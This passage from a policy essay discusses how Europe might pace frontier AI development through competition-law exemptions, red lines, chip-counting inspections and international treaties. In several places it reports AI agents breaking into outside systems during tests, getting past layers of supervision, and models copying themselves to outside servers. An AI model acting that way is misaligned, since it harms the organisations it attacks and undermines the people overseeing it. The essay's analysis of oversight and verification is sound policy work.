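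He had been moving towards this position for months. In June he argued that governments should have the power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Fudan University in Shanghai also describes an Anthropic report that proposed a way for the leading laboratories to slow or pause training together.

The September essay asked competing laboratories to slow down and let outside evaluators work inside them (Stanciuc, 2026, *Ursula Von der Leyen backs AI slowdown in State of the Union*). It also asked Washington to exempt them from antitrust law so that they could coordinate. In reply, Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and said he would accept such evaluators too (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Elon Musk also supported the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed it, saying that competition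 already gave companies a reason to build safely.

### Candour, copied language and doubt

Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute told Soares and Jahangir that von der Leyen had been "unusually direct" about the risks. But he thought Brussels still lacked clear red lines, meaning limits that a developer may not cross whatever the benefits. He thought it also lacked independent evaluation of the most powerful systems and an answer to what Europe would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control.

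Cori Crider of the Future of Tech Institute disliked hearing Amodei's rhetoric "copied almost wholesale". Her objection has some force, because a slowdown designed by the leading companies could protect their lead over smaller rivals. It would also save them money, so their support for a slowdown is weaker evidence of danger than it would be if slowing down were against their interests. But the break-ins of 2026 are evidence of danger regardless of what chief executives say.

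Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against lobbying, found it ironic that von der Leyen praised guardrails after the Commission had, in his view, joined the technology industry in weakening EU digital rules. The Commission was offering to help the companies with their own plan, though Stanciuc pointed out that it already had enforcement powers over the same models.

Members of the European Parliament were divided, and sceptics noted that most leading developers are outside Europe, according to Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026).

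### After the speech

Von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting with the laboratories and named no companies. As of early December, there seem to have been no public reports that the meeting had taken place.

The companies took some steps without her. In October Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a non-profit that tests AI, much the same access as its own employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced similar arrangements with METR and three other organisations, but kept the right to remove confidential information and ask for delays.

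Amodei also turned his proposal into principles for legislation. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, there are five:

1. Companies must assess risks.
2. They must accept testing and audits.
3. Outside evaluators must work inside them with the access that employees have.
4. A "speed limit" must stop AI systems from building their successors with little human help.
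5. Companies must pace the frontier more generally.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on choices such as whether developers are willing, or required, to hold back a model when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster.

European officials sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal questions about the summer's break-ins, and the EU's leaders discussed AI governance in Dublin. By late November, Brussels was looking at a global AI deal after the American midterm elections, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The AI Office had begun briefing its advisory forum on how far AI was automating AI research, the activity Amodei's speed limit would restrict.

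### How much time would pacing buy, and would it help China?

One common measure of progress is the length of the tasks that a model can finish alone, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. Fudan University cites figures from Anthropic's report, in which this length had grown from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to about 12 hours and was doubling roughly every four months. The time a model needs to get from tasks of length A to tasks of length B is:

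time = doubling time × log₂(B / A)

Going from 12 hours to a working month of about 160 hours takes 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months at the recorded pace and about 30 months at half that pace. Halving the pace would give safety researchers and governments about 15 more months, but whether the risk fell would depend on how they used the time.

Soares and Jahangir note that American officials and some executives argued that slowing down could give China an advantage. Suppose American developers lead Chinese ones by eight months and then halve their pace for a year. They make six months of progress while their rivals make twelve, so their lead shrinks to two months, and it would disappear after 16 months if they continued at half pace.

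This is a serious objection to a long slowdown by American companies alone. It is weaker against a short slowdown, and weaker still if Chinese developers learn partly by copying American models, because they would then slow down too. It does not apply to an agreement that binds both the United States and China.

### Four forms of limit

Europe could support at least four kinds of limit, which differ mainly in who has to agree.

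| Form | What it would limit | How anyone would check | Who could defect | What Europe could offer or withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pacing by companies | How fast the signatories improve their models | Evaluators inside the companies, and the companies' own reports | A signatory that falls behind; a company that never joined, such as Meta | Legal permission to coordinate |
| Conditions for the EU market | Which models companies may sell in Europe | Documents, tests and inspections by the AI Office | A company that leaves Europe or keeps its best model for itself | Access to European customers |
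| Agreement among middle powers | Training and sales in the member countries | Shared test results, incident reports and registers of chips | A member that wants a data centre or has its own developer | A larger joint market and parts of the chip supply chain |
| Treaty with the United States and China | The largest training runs, or automated AI research, everywhere | Chip counts, data-centre inspections and intelligence | Either superpower, in secret | Inspectors, experience and a neutral place to meet |

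### Pacing and competition law

A voluntary slowdown needs legal permission in Europe as well as in America. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies that restrict competition, explicitly including those that limit "technical development". The Commission can fine a company up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover for a breach, compared with 3 per cent under the AI Act.

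In 2021 the Commission used the rule to fine Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. A similar agreement between AI companies to delay better models would have a nobler purpose, but a lawyer would still see rivals restricting technical progress together.

An exception covers agreements that bring benefits and give consumers a fair share of them, so the Commission could explain in advance which kinds of coordination it would accept. It did this in April 2020, when it let medicine makers cooperate to prevent shortages during the Covid-19 pandemic. It might let AI companies share safety test results and delay a model that fails the tests, while still banning price agreements. This would cost almost nothing and is probably the most useful offer von der Leyen could make at a meeting with the laboratories.

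An evaluator inside a company can report that it has broken its promise and resumed training, but cannot switch off the computers. If four companies slow down and a fifth does not, the fifth gains customers, and investors press the other four to speed up again.

### Red lines as a condition of sale

The AI Act lets the Commission examine models and fine companies, but it does not limit how fast models improve. A company could release a stronger model every month if it assessed and reduced the risks each time.

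Red lines would add fixed limits. The EU's AI Act already bans certain uses of AI, such as scoring citizens by their behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. Legislators could also ban certain abilities, for example by prohibiting the sale of a model that can copy itself to outside computers without permission. In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing proposed a similar rule that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance.

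Such a rule would be hard to apply in borderline cases. A model might copy itself in 2 of 100 tests, and only when the testers had removed its safeguards. The law would have to specify which tests count, how many failures it allows, and whether the company or the regulator bears the burden of proof. If the company did, it could not sell a model that nobody can show to be controllable, which would answer Uuk's question about such systems. This would also keep many useful models out of Europe, since no current test can prove that a model will behave safely.

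The larger difficulty is that a sales ban would hardly slow development elsewhere. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe, leaves the market and cuts its training budget by the same share. If training runs keep growing fivefold a year, the company would reach any given scale later by:

log(1 / 0.8) / log(5) ≈ 0.14 years

That is about seven weeks, and investors might cover the shortfall. The threat of exclusion could still have more effect than exclusion itself, because a company may choose to let evaluators in rather than lose a fifth of its sales.

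Parliaments could push governments towards such rules. By December 2025 more than 100 members of the British Parliament had backed ControlAI's campaign for binding rules on superintelligence, although their support is not a vote by either house. A resolution of the European Parliament would not be binding, because the Commission normally has to propose EU laws.

### What inspectors could count

A limit on development itself, wherever it happens, needs a different kind of check. Advanced AI requires large numbers of specialised chips, and inspectors can count chips more easily than they can measure ideas. A system of checks might work like this:

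1. Chipmakers report how many advanced chips they sell and to whom.
2. The owners declare which data centres hold them.
3. Inspectors visit, count the chips and compare the electricity bill with the declared use.
4. They check what the chips did. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep records of the training, and inspectors could rerun small parts of it to see whether the records were true.
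5. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers look for chips that nobody declared.

The number of chips sets an upper limit on how much training anyone can do:

training operations = chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Suppose a treaty bans training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's threshold. A modern chip performs about 10^15 operations per second, and developers might use 40 per cent of that capacity.

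| Chips | Operations needed | Time to finish |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000, in a declared data centre | 10^26 | 29 days |
| 5,000, hidden | 10^26 | 579 days |
| 5,000, hidden, two years later with better algorithms | 1.1 × 10^25 | 64 days |

A small hidden data centre poses little threat at first. But if algorithms improve threefold a year, after two years the same chips could produce an equally capable model in a ninth of the time, or about nine weeks. A treaty limiting computing power would therefore have to lower its limit regularly, and countries would have to negotiate each reduction.

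Counting chips would also miss much of what worries Amodei. Thousands of AI agents doing AI research use chips in much the same way as a chatbot answering customers, so an inspector could not tell them apart by counting chips. Someone would have to see what the agents were working on, which means reading a company's most valuable secrets. This is an argument for giving evaluators the same access as employees, although no government would welcome a rival's citizens in that role.

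Europe has experience with international inspections that would be relevant to limiting advanced AI. Euratom, the EU's nuclear energy community, has inspected civil nuclear material in its member states for decades, even though national security remains the responsibility of each state. Its inspections exclude material for military use, and an AI treaty would probably also exclude military uses. Europe also hosts the International Atomic Energy Agency, in Vienna, and the body that verifies the ban on chemical weapons, in The Hague.

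In the 1980s, Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme even as international inspectors were visiting the sites it had declared. Governments later gave inspectors wider powers, but undeclared sites are still the hardest part of their job.

### What Canada and Britain would add

Von der Leyen's partners could use an existing international network of AI testing bodies to agree on common tests, so that a company could not choose the most lenient one. Canada, Britain, France and the EU have belonged to the network since 2024. It also includes Japan, South Korea and the United States, but not China.

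Britain has more AI testers than the EU, and both Britain and Canada belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, so closer cooperation with them might bring some warnings to the EU sooner. It would not guarantee this, because allies normally need American permission to pass on American secrets.

The European Commission wants to deepen the partnership by making Canada the EU's first associate member and building a technology alliance with it. Von der Leyen has also proposed a European Security Council that would work with Canada, Norway, Britain and Ukraine, though the Commission's summary does not say that the council would deal with AI.

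Middle powers would have more bargaining power together than alone. If a group of them accounted for 40 per cent of a company's revenue, losing all of it would delay the company by almost four months instead of seven weeks, on the same assumptions as before. That would still not slow the company much, but the group would gain influence over the conditions under which companies develop AI, such as who tests a model and who is told about an accident.

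The agreement's own members could undermine it. France has Mistral, which opposes a slowdown, and several governments want American companies to build data centres. A country that accepted weaker tests could attract the investment that its partners had turned away. EU law limits this among the 27 member states but does not bind Britain or Canada.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Only a treaty that includes the United States and China could slow AI development in both leading countries. After a summit in September 2026, the American government announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway AI agent for an attack.

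Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that, in China's account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this.

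These are signs of interest, but neither president announced a ceiling on training, an inspection or a penalty. Still, China's stated concern is evidence against the claim that Beijing would never discuss restraint.

The talks are bilateral, so Europeans do not take part. They have a better chance of influencing the two superpowers in the G20, where the EU, France, Germany, Italy and Britain are also members. Britain plans to seek a global agreement on AI during its 2027 G20 presidency. As part of that agreement, it could propose something modest that both powers have already hinted at, such as a common definition of a serious AI incident and a deadline for reporting one.

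### The United Nations

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, both covering non-military AI. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations. The panel's 40 experts summarise the evidence each year without telling governments what to do. The dialogue brings together governments, companies and others, with meetings planned for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can limit AI models or inspect the laboratories that develop them.

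The American government opposed even this. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and many European countries voted in favour. A UN majority can therefore support shared science without American consent, but it cannot make American companies open their data centres.

Campaigners have asked the UN for more. In September 2025 a group that included Geoffrey Hinton and two former European leaders, Mary Robinson of Ireland and Enrico Letta of Italy, called on governments to agree international red lines by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, the two countries that matter most had come no closer to an agreement than a spoken promise of guardrails. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal asked for a slower step, a study of a possible international institution. That request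 is easier to grant, but an institution that starts work in 2030 would come too late if the fastest forecasts are right.

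## Does treating AI as a security matter make a catastrophe less likely?

Governments cite security to justify both limiting advanced AI and building more of it. Treating AI as a security matter probably makes a catastrophe less likely when officials put the extra money and attention into testing and containing models, and when rival states accept similar checks. It probably makes one more likely when each state mainly wants to get ahead. European governments are putting some of their effort into such checks and some into getting ahead.

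### What a security label brings

The best evidence that treating something as a security matter brings in money comes from industrial policy. *How EU industrial policy got its groove back* (2026), an article in the *Journal of European Public Policy*, examines four EU measures, including the Chips Act, which supports chip-making in Europe. It argues that economic pressure from China and the United States let the Commission present industrial policy as a security matter. Governments that had long opposed state intervention then accepted it. However, tight budgets and disagreements between member states kept the EU from matching American and Chinese spending.

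But officials spend the money on whichever threat they have in mind. Fear of dependence has attracted far more money than fear of catastrophe. The EU and its member states plan to put about €10 billion into AI gigafactories, more than 200 times the €46 million with which the AI Office started. Britain is a partial exception, since its government gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) an extra £120 million in October 2026.

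Security agencies also receive information that regulators do not. For example, American officials told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre about the new weaknesses in encryption. EU countries benefit less from this sharing because none belongs to the Five Eyes alliance.

Secrecy is useful when publication would help an attacker, as it might with some of AISI's biology tests.

It is less clear that treating AI as a security matter holds leaders' attention for long, because AI then has to compete with military threats. The EU's leaders held their first dedicated discussion of AI after the summer's break-ins, but the war in Ukraine took up much of the meeting.

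Supporters can also point out that markets give companies too little reason to reduce very large risks. Suppose a company could spend €20 million on safeguards that cut the chance of a €100 billion disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 per cent. The expected saving to society is €100 million. But if the company would go bankrupt after paying €5 billion, its own expected saving is only €5 million, which is less than the safeguards cost.

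A government should make AI companies pay for safety measures, but it doesn't need to invoke national security. The EU already uses ordinary law to make manufacturers of lifts and medicines pay for safety, and the AI Act's rules on systemic risk work similarly.

### What it can make worse

The political scientist Nathan Sears argued that policy on threats to human survival should protect humankind as a whole, and warned in *Existential security* (2020) that a national-security approach could make such threats worse. *Against Aschenbrenner* applies his ideas to AI. It criticises a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner for treating AI as a national contest, and argues that this way of talking helps create the dangerous world it describes.

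The Commission's plan for the defence industry is a European example, since it aims to make "risk-taking" normal in weapons development. Defenders of the plan can reply that Russia will develop AI weapons whatever Europeans call their policy, but this is a stronger reason to hurry with cheap drones than with command systems.

Security language can describe a danger to everyone, not just to one nation. The leaders who signed the Finnish and Norwegian appeal in September 2026 used it this way and asked for common rules. Hobson (2023), in *Existential security*, a discussion of Sears's work, asks whether this approach would safeguard humanity or globalise power. A few governments that claimed to speak for humankind could impose rules on countries that had no part in writing them.

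Another objection is that governments exempt their own systems. The AI Act does not cover a model that an intelligence service adapts for hacking, although such a model could do great damage if it escaped. Governments reply that they cannot let civilian inspectors publish the weaknesses of their weapons, but inspectors can have security clearances. Britain has a regulator inside the Ministry of Defence that checks the safety of nuclear submarines' reactors, and could set up a similar body for military AI. It would not be fully independent, but it would be better than letting each unit check itself.

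Secrecy can also keep evidence from scientists and the public. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that ministers created AISI without legislation, and that nobody has to tell Parliament or the public when a company refuses to let AISI test a model. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to its partners without British testing, the public found out from a newspaper.

This criticism is fair, but a security institute can still be open. AISI published the design and results of its hacking tests on Mythos Preview within days. Companies also keep evidence secret for commercial reasons, whether or not governments call AI a security matter. The EU has brought outside scientists into its oversight through the AI Act's Scientific Panel, which first met in person on 23 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*.

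Finally, critics say that focusing on national threats draws attention away from shared ones. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of AI testing, notes that Britain and the United States both renamed their AI safety institutes, and that the theme in the international summits' names changed from "Safety" at Bletchley to "Action" in Paris and "Impact" in Delhi. It finds a separate cause for each change, but argues that together they moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release.

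AISI's work only partly fits this argument. It still tests for loss of control and help with biological weapons, which threaten people far beyond Britain. But it dropped its work on bias, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* argues that this change left the people affected by AI with less chance to challenge it.

### What studies of official texts have found

Academic studies suggest that the EU was still treating AI mainly as a matter for ordinary regulation until about 2025. Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, compared official policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, dating from 2023 to 2025. Their software moved a window of 15 words through each text and recorded which terms appeared together. It then scored each pair:

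score = ln[p(x,y) / (p(x) × p(y))] / −ln p(x,y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain one term, p(y) the share that contain the other, and p(x,y) the share that contain both. A score of 0 means the terms appear together no more often than by chance, and 1 means they always appear together.

| Texts | Term most closely linked to "safety" | Score | Windows containing that term |
|---|---|---|---|
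| EU | Health | 0.52 | 975 |
| United States | Robustness | 0.38 | 15 |
| China | Stability | 0.24 | 135 |

In the EU texts, "safety" appeared in 73 per cent of the windows that contained "health", compared with about 22 per cent of all windows. The link between "safety" and "threat" was much weaker, with a score of 0.14. Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States as a system to make reliable, and China as part of social order. They argue that governments that agree on "AI safety" may therefore mean different things by it.

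The evidence is stronger for the EU than for the United States. The American result seems to rest on a single use of "robustness", because a word that appears once falls inside 15 overlapping windows. The EU result is to be expected, since the EU texts include a long product-safety law. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts do not show how officials enforce the rules.

Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese engineers use one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security, as *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) explains. The British institute's old and new names could therefore look identical in Chinese. Negotiators can avoid this confusion by naming the event they want to prevent, such as a model copying itself to outside servers, instead of relying on the word "safety".

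*Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis* (2025) used software to sort passages of EU policy into topics. It found that the main themes before the AI Act were ethics, data and risks to vulnerable groups, and that afterwards they were legal duties such as documentation, risk assessment and enforcement. This was a move from ethics to law rather than to emergency powers.

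For *Fortifying Digital Europe*, a doctoral thesis at Vilnius University, Lingevičius (2025) analysed the language of EU strategy documents and conducted interviews. He found that the EU had "riskified" AI more than it had securitised it, meaning that it treated AI more as a risk for officials to manage through routine assessments and rules than as a threat that calls for exceptional measures.

According to Lingevičius, the EU wants to protect fundamental rights, democracy and people's ability to stay in control, and also to become a "fortress" that depends less on foreign powers. In separate work on military AI, he found that EU texts described it in terms of transformation, insecurity and "uncontrolled automation", even though the EU kept military AI out of its civilian AI policy.

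Routine management has an advantage in dealing with catastrophic risk because inspectors keep working after leaders lose interest. But it is slow, and a company that follows every reporting rule could still take five days to tell the AI Office that a model had copied itself. None of these studies covers the events of 2026, when leaders' language changed most.

### Three groups of critics

Rights organisations worry that governments will use security to justify surveillance and avoid scrutiny. Statewatch, which monitors civil liberties in Europe, describes a "silicon curtain" of secrecy around police and border systems. The AI Act lets authorities register many of these systems in a non-public part of the EU's database. The Elders, a group of former presidents and other public figures, also warn about mass surveillance and reject the claim that geopolitical competition matters more than public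 safety.

The break-ins of 2026 began in companies' own test environments, so more surveillance of travellers or protesters would not have prevented them. This supports the critics on one important point. The case for surveillance of suspected terrorists is stronger, since MI5 has caught would-be attackers using AI, but it supports targeted warrants more than watching everyone.

Some researchers think talk of AGI or extinction is exaggerated. Their best-known dispute with the Commission began in May 2025, when Ursula von der Leyen told a budget conference that officials had once thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, but "now we expect this to happen already next year", according to The National (2025).

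In November 2025 more than 70 AI scientists asked her to retract the statement and seek impartial evidence, RTÉ reported. In their letter, which *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, they wrote that the Commission had disclosed relying on statements by Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Jensen Huang, who run Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia. The scientists called these "marketing statements".

*AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) also described how such forecasts could harm the public. It said the EU wanted to triple its data-centre capacity, although data centres already used 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Around Dublin, the share was 48 per cent in 2023. By the time the paper was published, more than 200 scientists and scholars had signed the letter.

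Events have supported von der Leyen's forecast more than her critics' view. "Approach human reasoning" is vague, but in 2026 AI agents completed software tasks that take a skilled person a day.

The scientists were still right about the Commission's method. A forecast can prove accurate even when the evidence for it was poor, and chief executives have a financial interest in how governments see their products. In the Leiden Declaration of 2026, which more than 150 professors backed, mathematicians warned governments not to believe companies' publicity about AI's mathematical ability, according to Mind Matters. Von der Leyen relied on chief executives again in September 2026, this time to argue for a slowdown. She would have had a stronger case in both speeches if she could have cited European test results.

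Safety researchers make the opposite complaint, that policy is far too weak for the danger. *Position* argues that observing how a model behaves is not enough to verify the safety claims governments now ask for. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute also wants red lines and independent evaluation. The events of 2026 support the safety researchers most directly. Models broke into outside systems, AISI's directors told the prime minister that no reliable proof of safety exists for more powerful models, and by early December the Commission had imposed no fines and ordered no recalls.

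Some evidence points the other way. People could still stop the systems involved, and the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. But these facts give little reassurance about stronger models, because an agent that recklessly attacks real companies during a test has already got past several layers of supervision.

Security agencies could give researchers who study catastrophic AI risks what they have long asked for, including staff, secure computers and direct access to leaders. But the agencies could also classify the results, and university researchers who thought a test was flawed would then be unable to examine and correct it.

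### What the Commission's own advisers recommended

On 16 November 2026 the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, which both advise the Commission, published a joint statement. It appeared as the Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, and tried to combine safety, security and individual rights in one policy. The Commission described a joint statement from the two groups as unusual, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary from an American non-profit.

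The advisers call AI exceptional because of how fast it develops and how many parts of life it affects. Models are becoming more capable and autonomous, while people, public services and infrastructure are coming to depend on them. For these reasons, the advisers argue that traditional guard rails are no longer enough. They make four main recommendations:

- The EU should not weaken its existing laws. It should enforce the AI Act and keep its rules up to date, with safety and security as "absolute prerequisites".
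- The pace of development and deployment should depend on the danger. Low-risk uses can move faster, but uses that are high-risk, highly autonomous or hard to reverse need stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards.
- Europe should be able to evaluate AI without relying on the companies or on other countries. This requires expertise, testing facilities and more technological sovereignty.
- Europe should build a safety system that learns from experience, with constant monitoring, incident reports, studies of near misses and international cooperation.

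The second recommendation is the most useful for preventing a catastrophe, because it concerns whether people could undo a mistake. Some mistakes can be corrected, such as a badly written hospital letter, but nobody can recall a model that has copied itself around the world. One weakness is that the recommendation refers to "deployments", while the break-ins of 2026 happened during testing.

The statement's aim of protecting human agency, meaning people's ability to make and act on their own decisions, is harder to put into practice. DG Humana describes a hypothetical clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants for housing. She has 40 minutes to check 200 names, or 12 seconds each, and cannot see how the tool produced its reasons. She can change the list but has little basis for changing it, and the applicants have no say. A soldier who checks an AI's warning of an attack could be in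 a similar position.

The statement is only advisory, so the Commission can ignore it. It still suggests that Europe need not choose between rights and security, since stronger testing and public incident reports would serve both.

### What happened with nuclear weapons

Governments have faced before a technology that threatened everyone. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Americans wanted to keep their bombs until the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them to destroy the bombs first, and the talks failed.

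Historians and political scientists disagree about the main reason states repeatedly fail to act against threats to humanity. In his dissertation, Nathan Sears found that whether states act depends mainly on whether the great powers agree or are rivals (the abstract is on a memorial page, *Nathan A Sears (1987–2023)*).

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) draws lessons from the history of the atomic bomb. A summary by the same author, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, stresses disagreement about the danger itself. Leading scientists wanted international control, but President Harry Truman was only half persuaded that the bomb required it. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* adds that policymakers tend to treat such a danger as something humanity can live with indefinitely.

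National-security motives later produced cooperation. The American and Soviet governments helped to write the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 because they feared that more countries would get the bomb, and the Soviets were especially worried about West Germany. Under the treaty, members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them in return for help with civil nuclear power and a promise of eventual disarmament. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy had feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s. Nine have it today. The treaty is only part of the reason, because American protection also gave allies such as West Germany less need for a bomb of their own.

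The same motives have blocked disarmament. The nuclear powers were willing to limit other countries' weapons but not to give up their own. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) argues that their reluctance also comes from ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of its own identity. France, for example, would find it hard to separate its nuclear weapons from its idea of national independence.

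An AI treaty modelled on this bargain would let the United States and China keep the strongest models while all other countries accepted limits. It might reduce the number of dangerous projects, but the United States and China could still lose control of their own models.

The comparison with nuclear weapons also fails in other ways. A bomb needs uranium or plutonium, which inspectors can measure, whereas anyone who steals a model's weights can copy them in hours. Private companies lead AI development and earn money from it, and AI has civilian uses, such as in hospitals, that warheads do not. But one difference makes cooperation easier. A nuclear weapon threatens mainly the enemy, while an AI system that escapes human control could first harm the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to accept limits, even if it did not trust its rival.

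### What happened with pandemics and biological weapons

In 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme, partly because the weapons added little to the country's nuclear forces and could become a cheap alternative to nuclear weapons for other countries. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, but it had no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its own programme.

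In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet military laboratory in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia's president admitted the military cause only in 1992. The case is a warning about state AI systems that are exempt from regulation, because a government that lost control of a secret model might also invent a harmless explanation. Other countries would then lose time they needed to search their own servers for it.

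During the Covid-19 pandemic, European governments acted first against one another and then together. In early March 2020, as hospitals in Italy filled up, France seized stocks of masks and Germany banned exports of protective equipment. Both were protecting their own populations, but they left their neighbours short. The Commission responded with controls on exports from the EU as a whole, and Germany lifted its ban. Later that year the Commission negotiated vaccine contracts for all the member states, so that the richest could not outbid the rest.

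Cooperation beyond Europe was weaker. In March 2021 Italy blocked a shipment of about 250,000 vaccine doses to Australia. In May 2025 the World Health Organization's members adopted a pandemic agreement without the United States. They left one of the hardest questions, how to share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

In 2007, Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples abroad because foreign companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. Sharing became more reliable after governments agreed in 2011 that countries providing samples should get something in return. Companies and states might report AI accidents more readily if they too got something in return for each report, such as access to warnings from the others.

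Governments have weaker motives to cooperate on AI than the pandemic comparison suggests. No government wants a new virus to keep circulating, so once an outbreak starts, governments mostly share a goal and argue about costs. But an advanced model can bring its owner money and military power until it fails, and a government that reports a near miss may have to switch off something it values.
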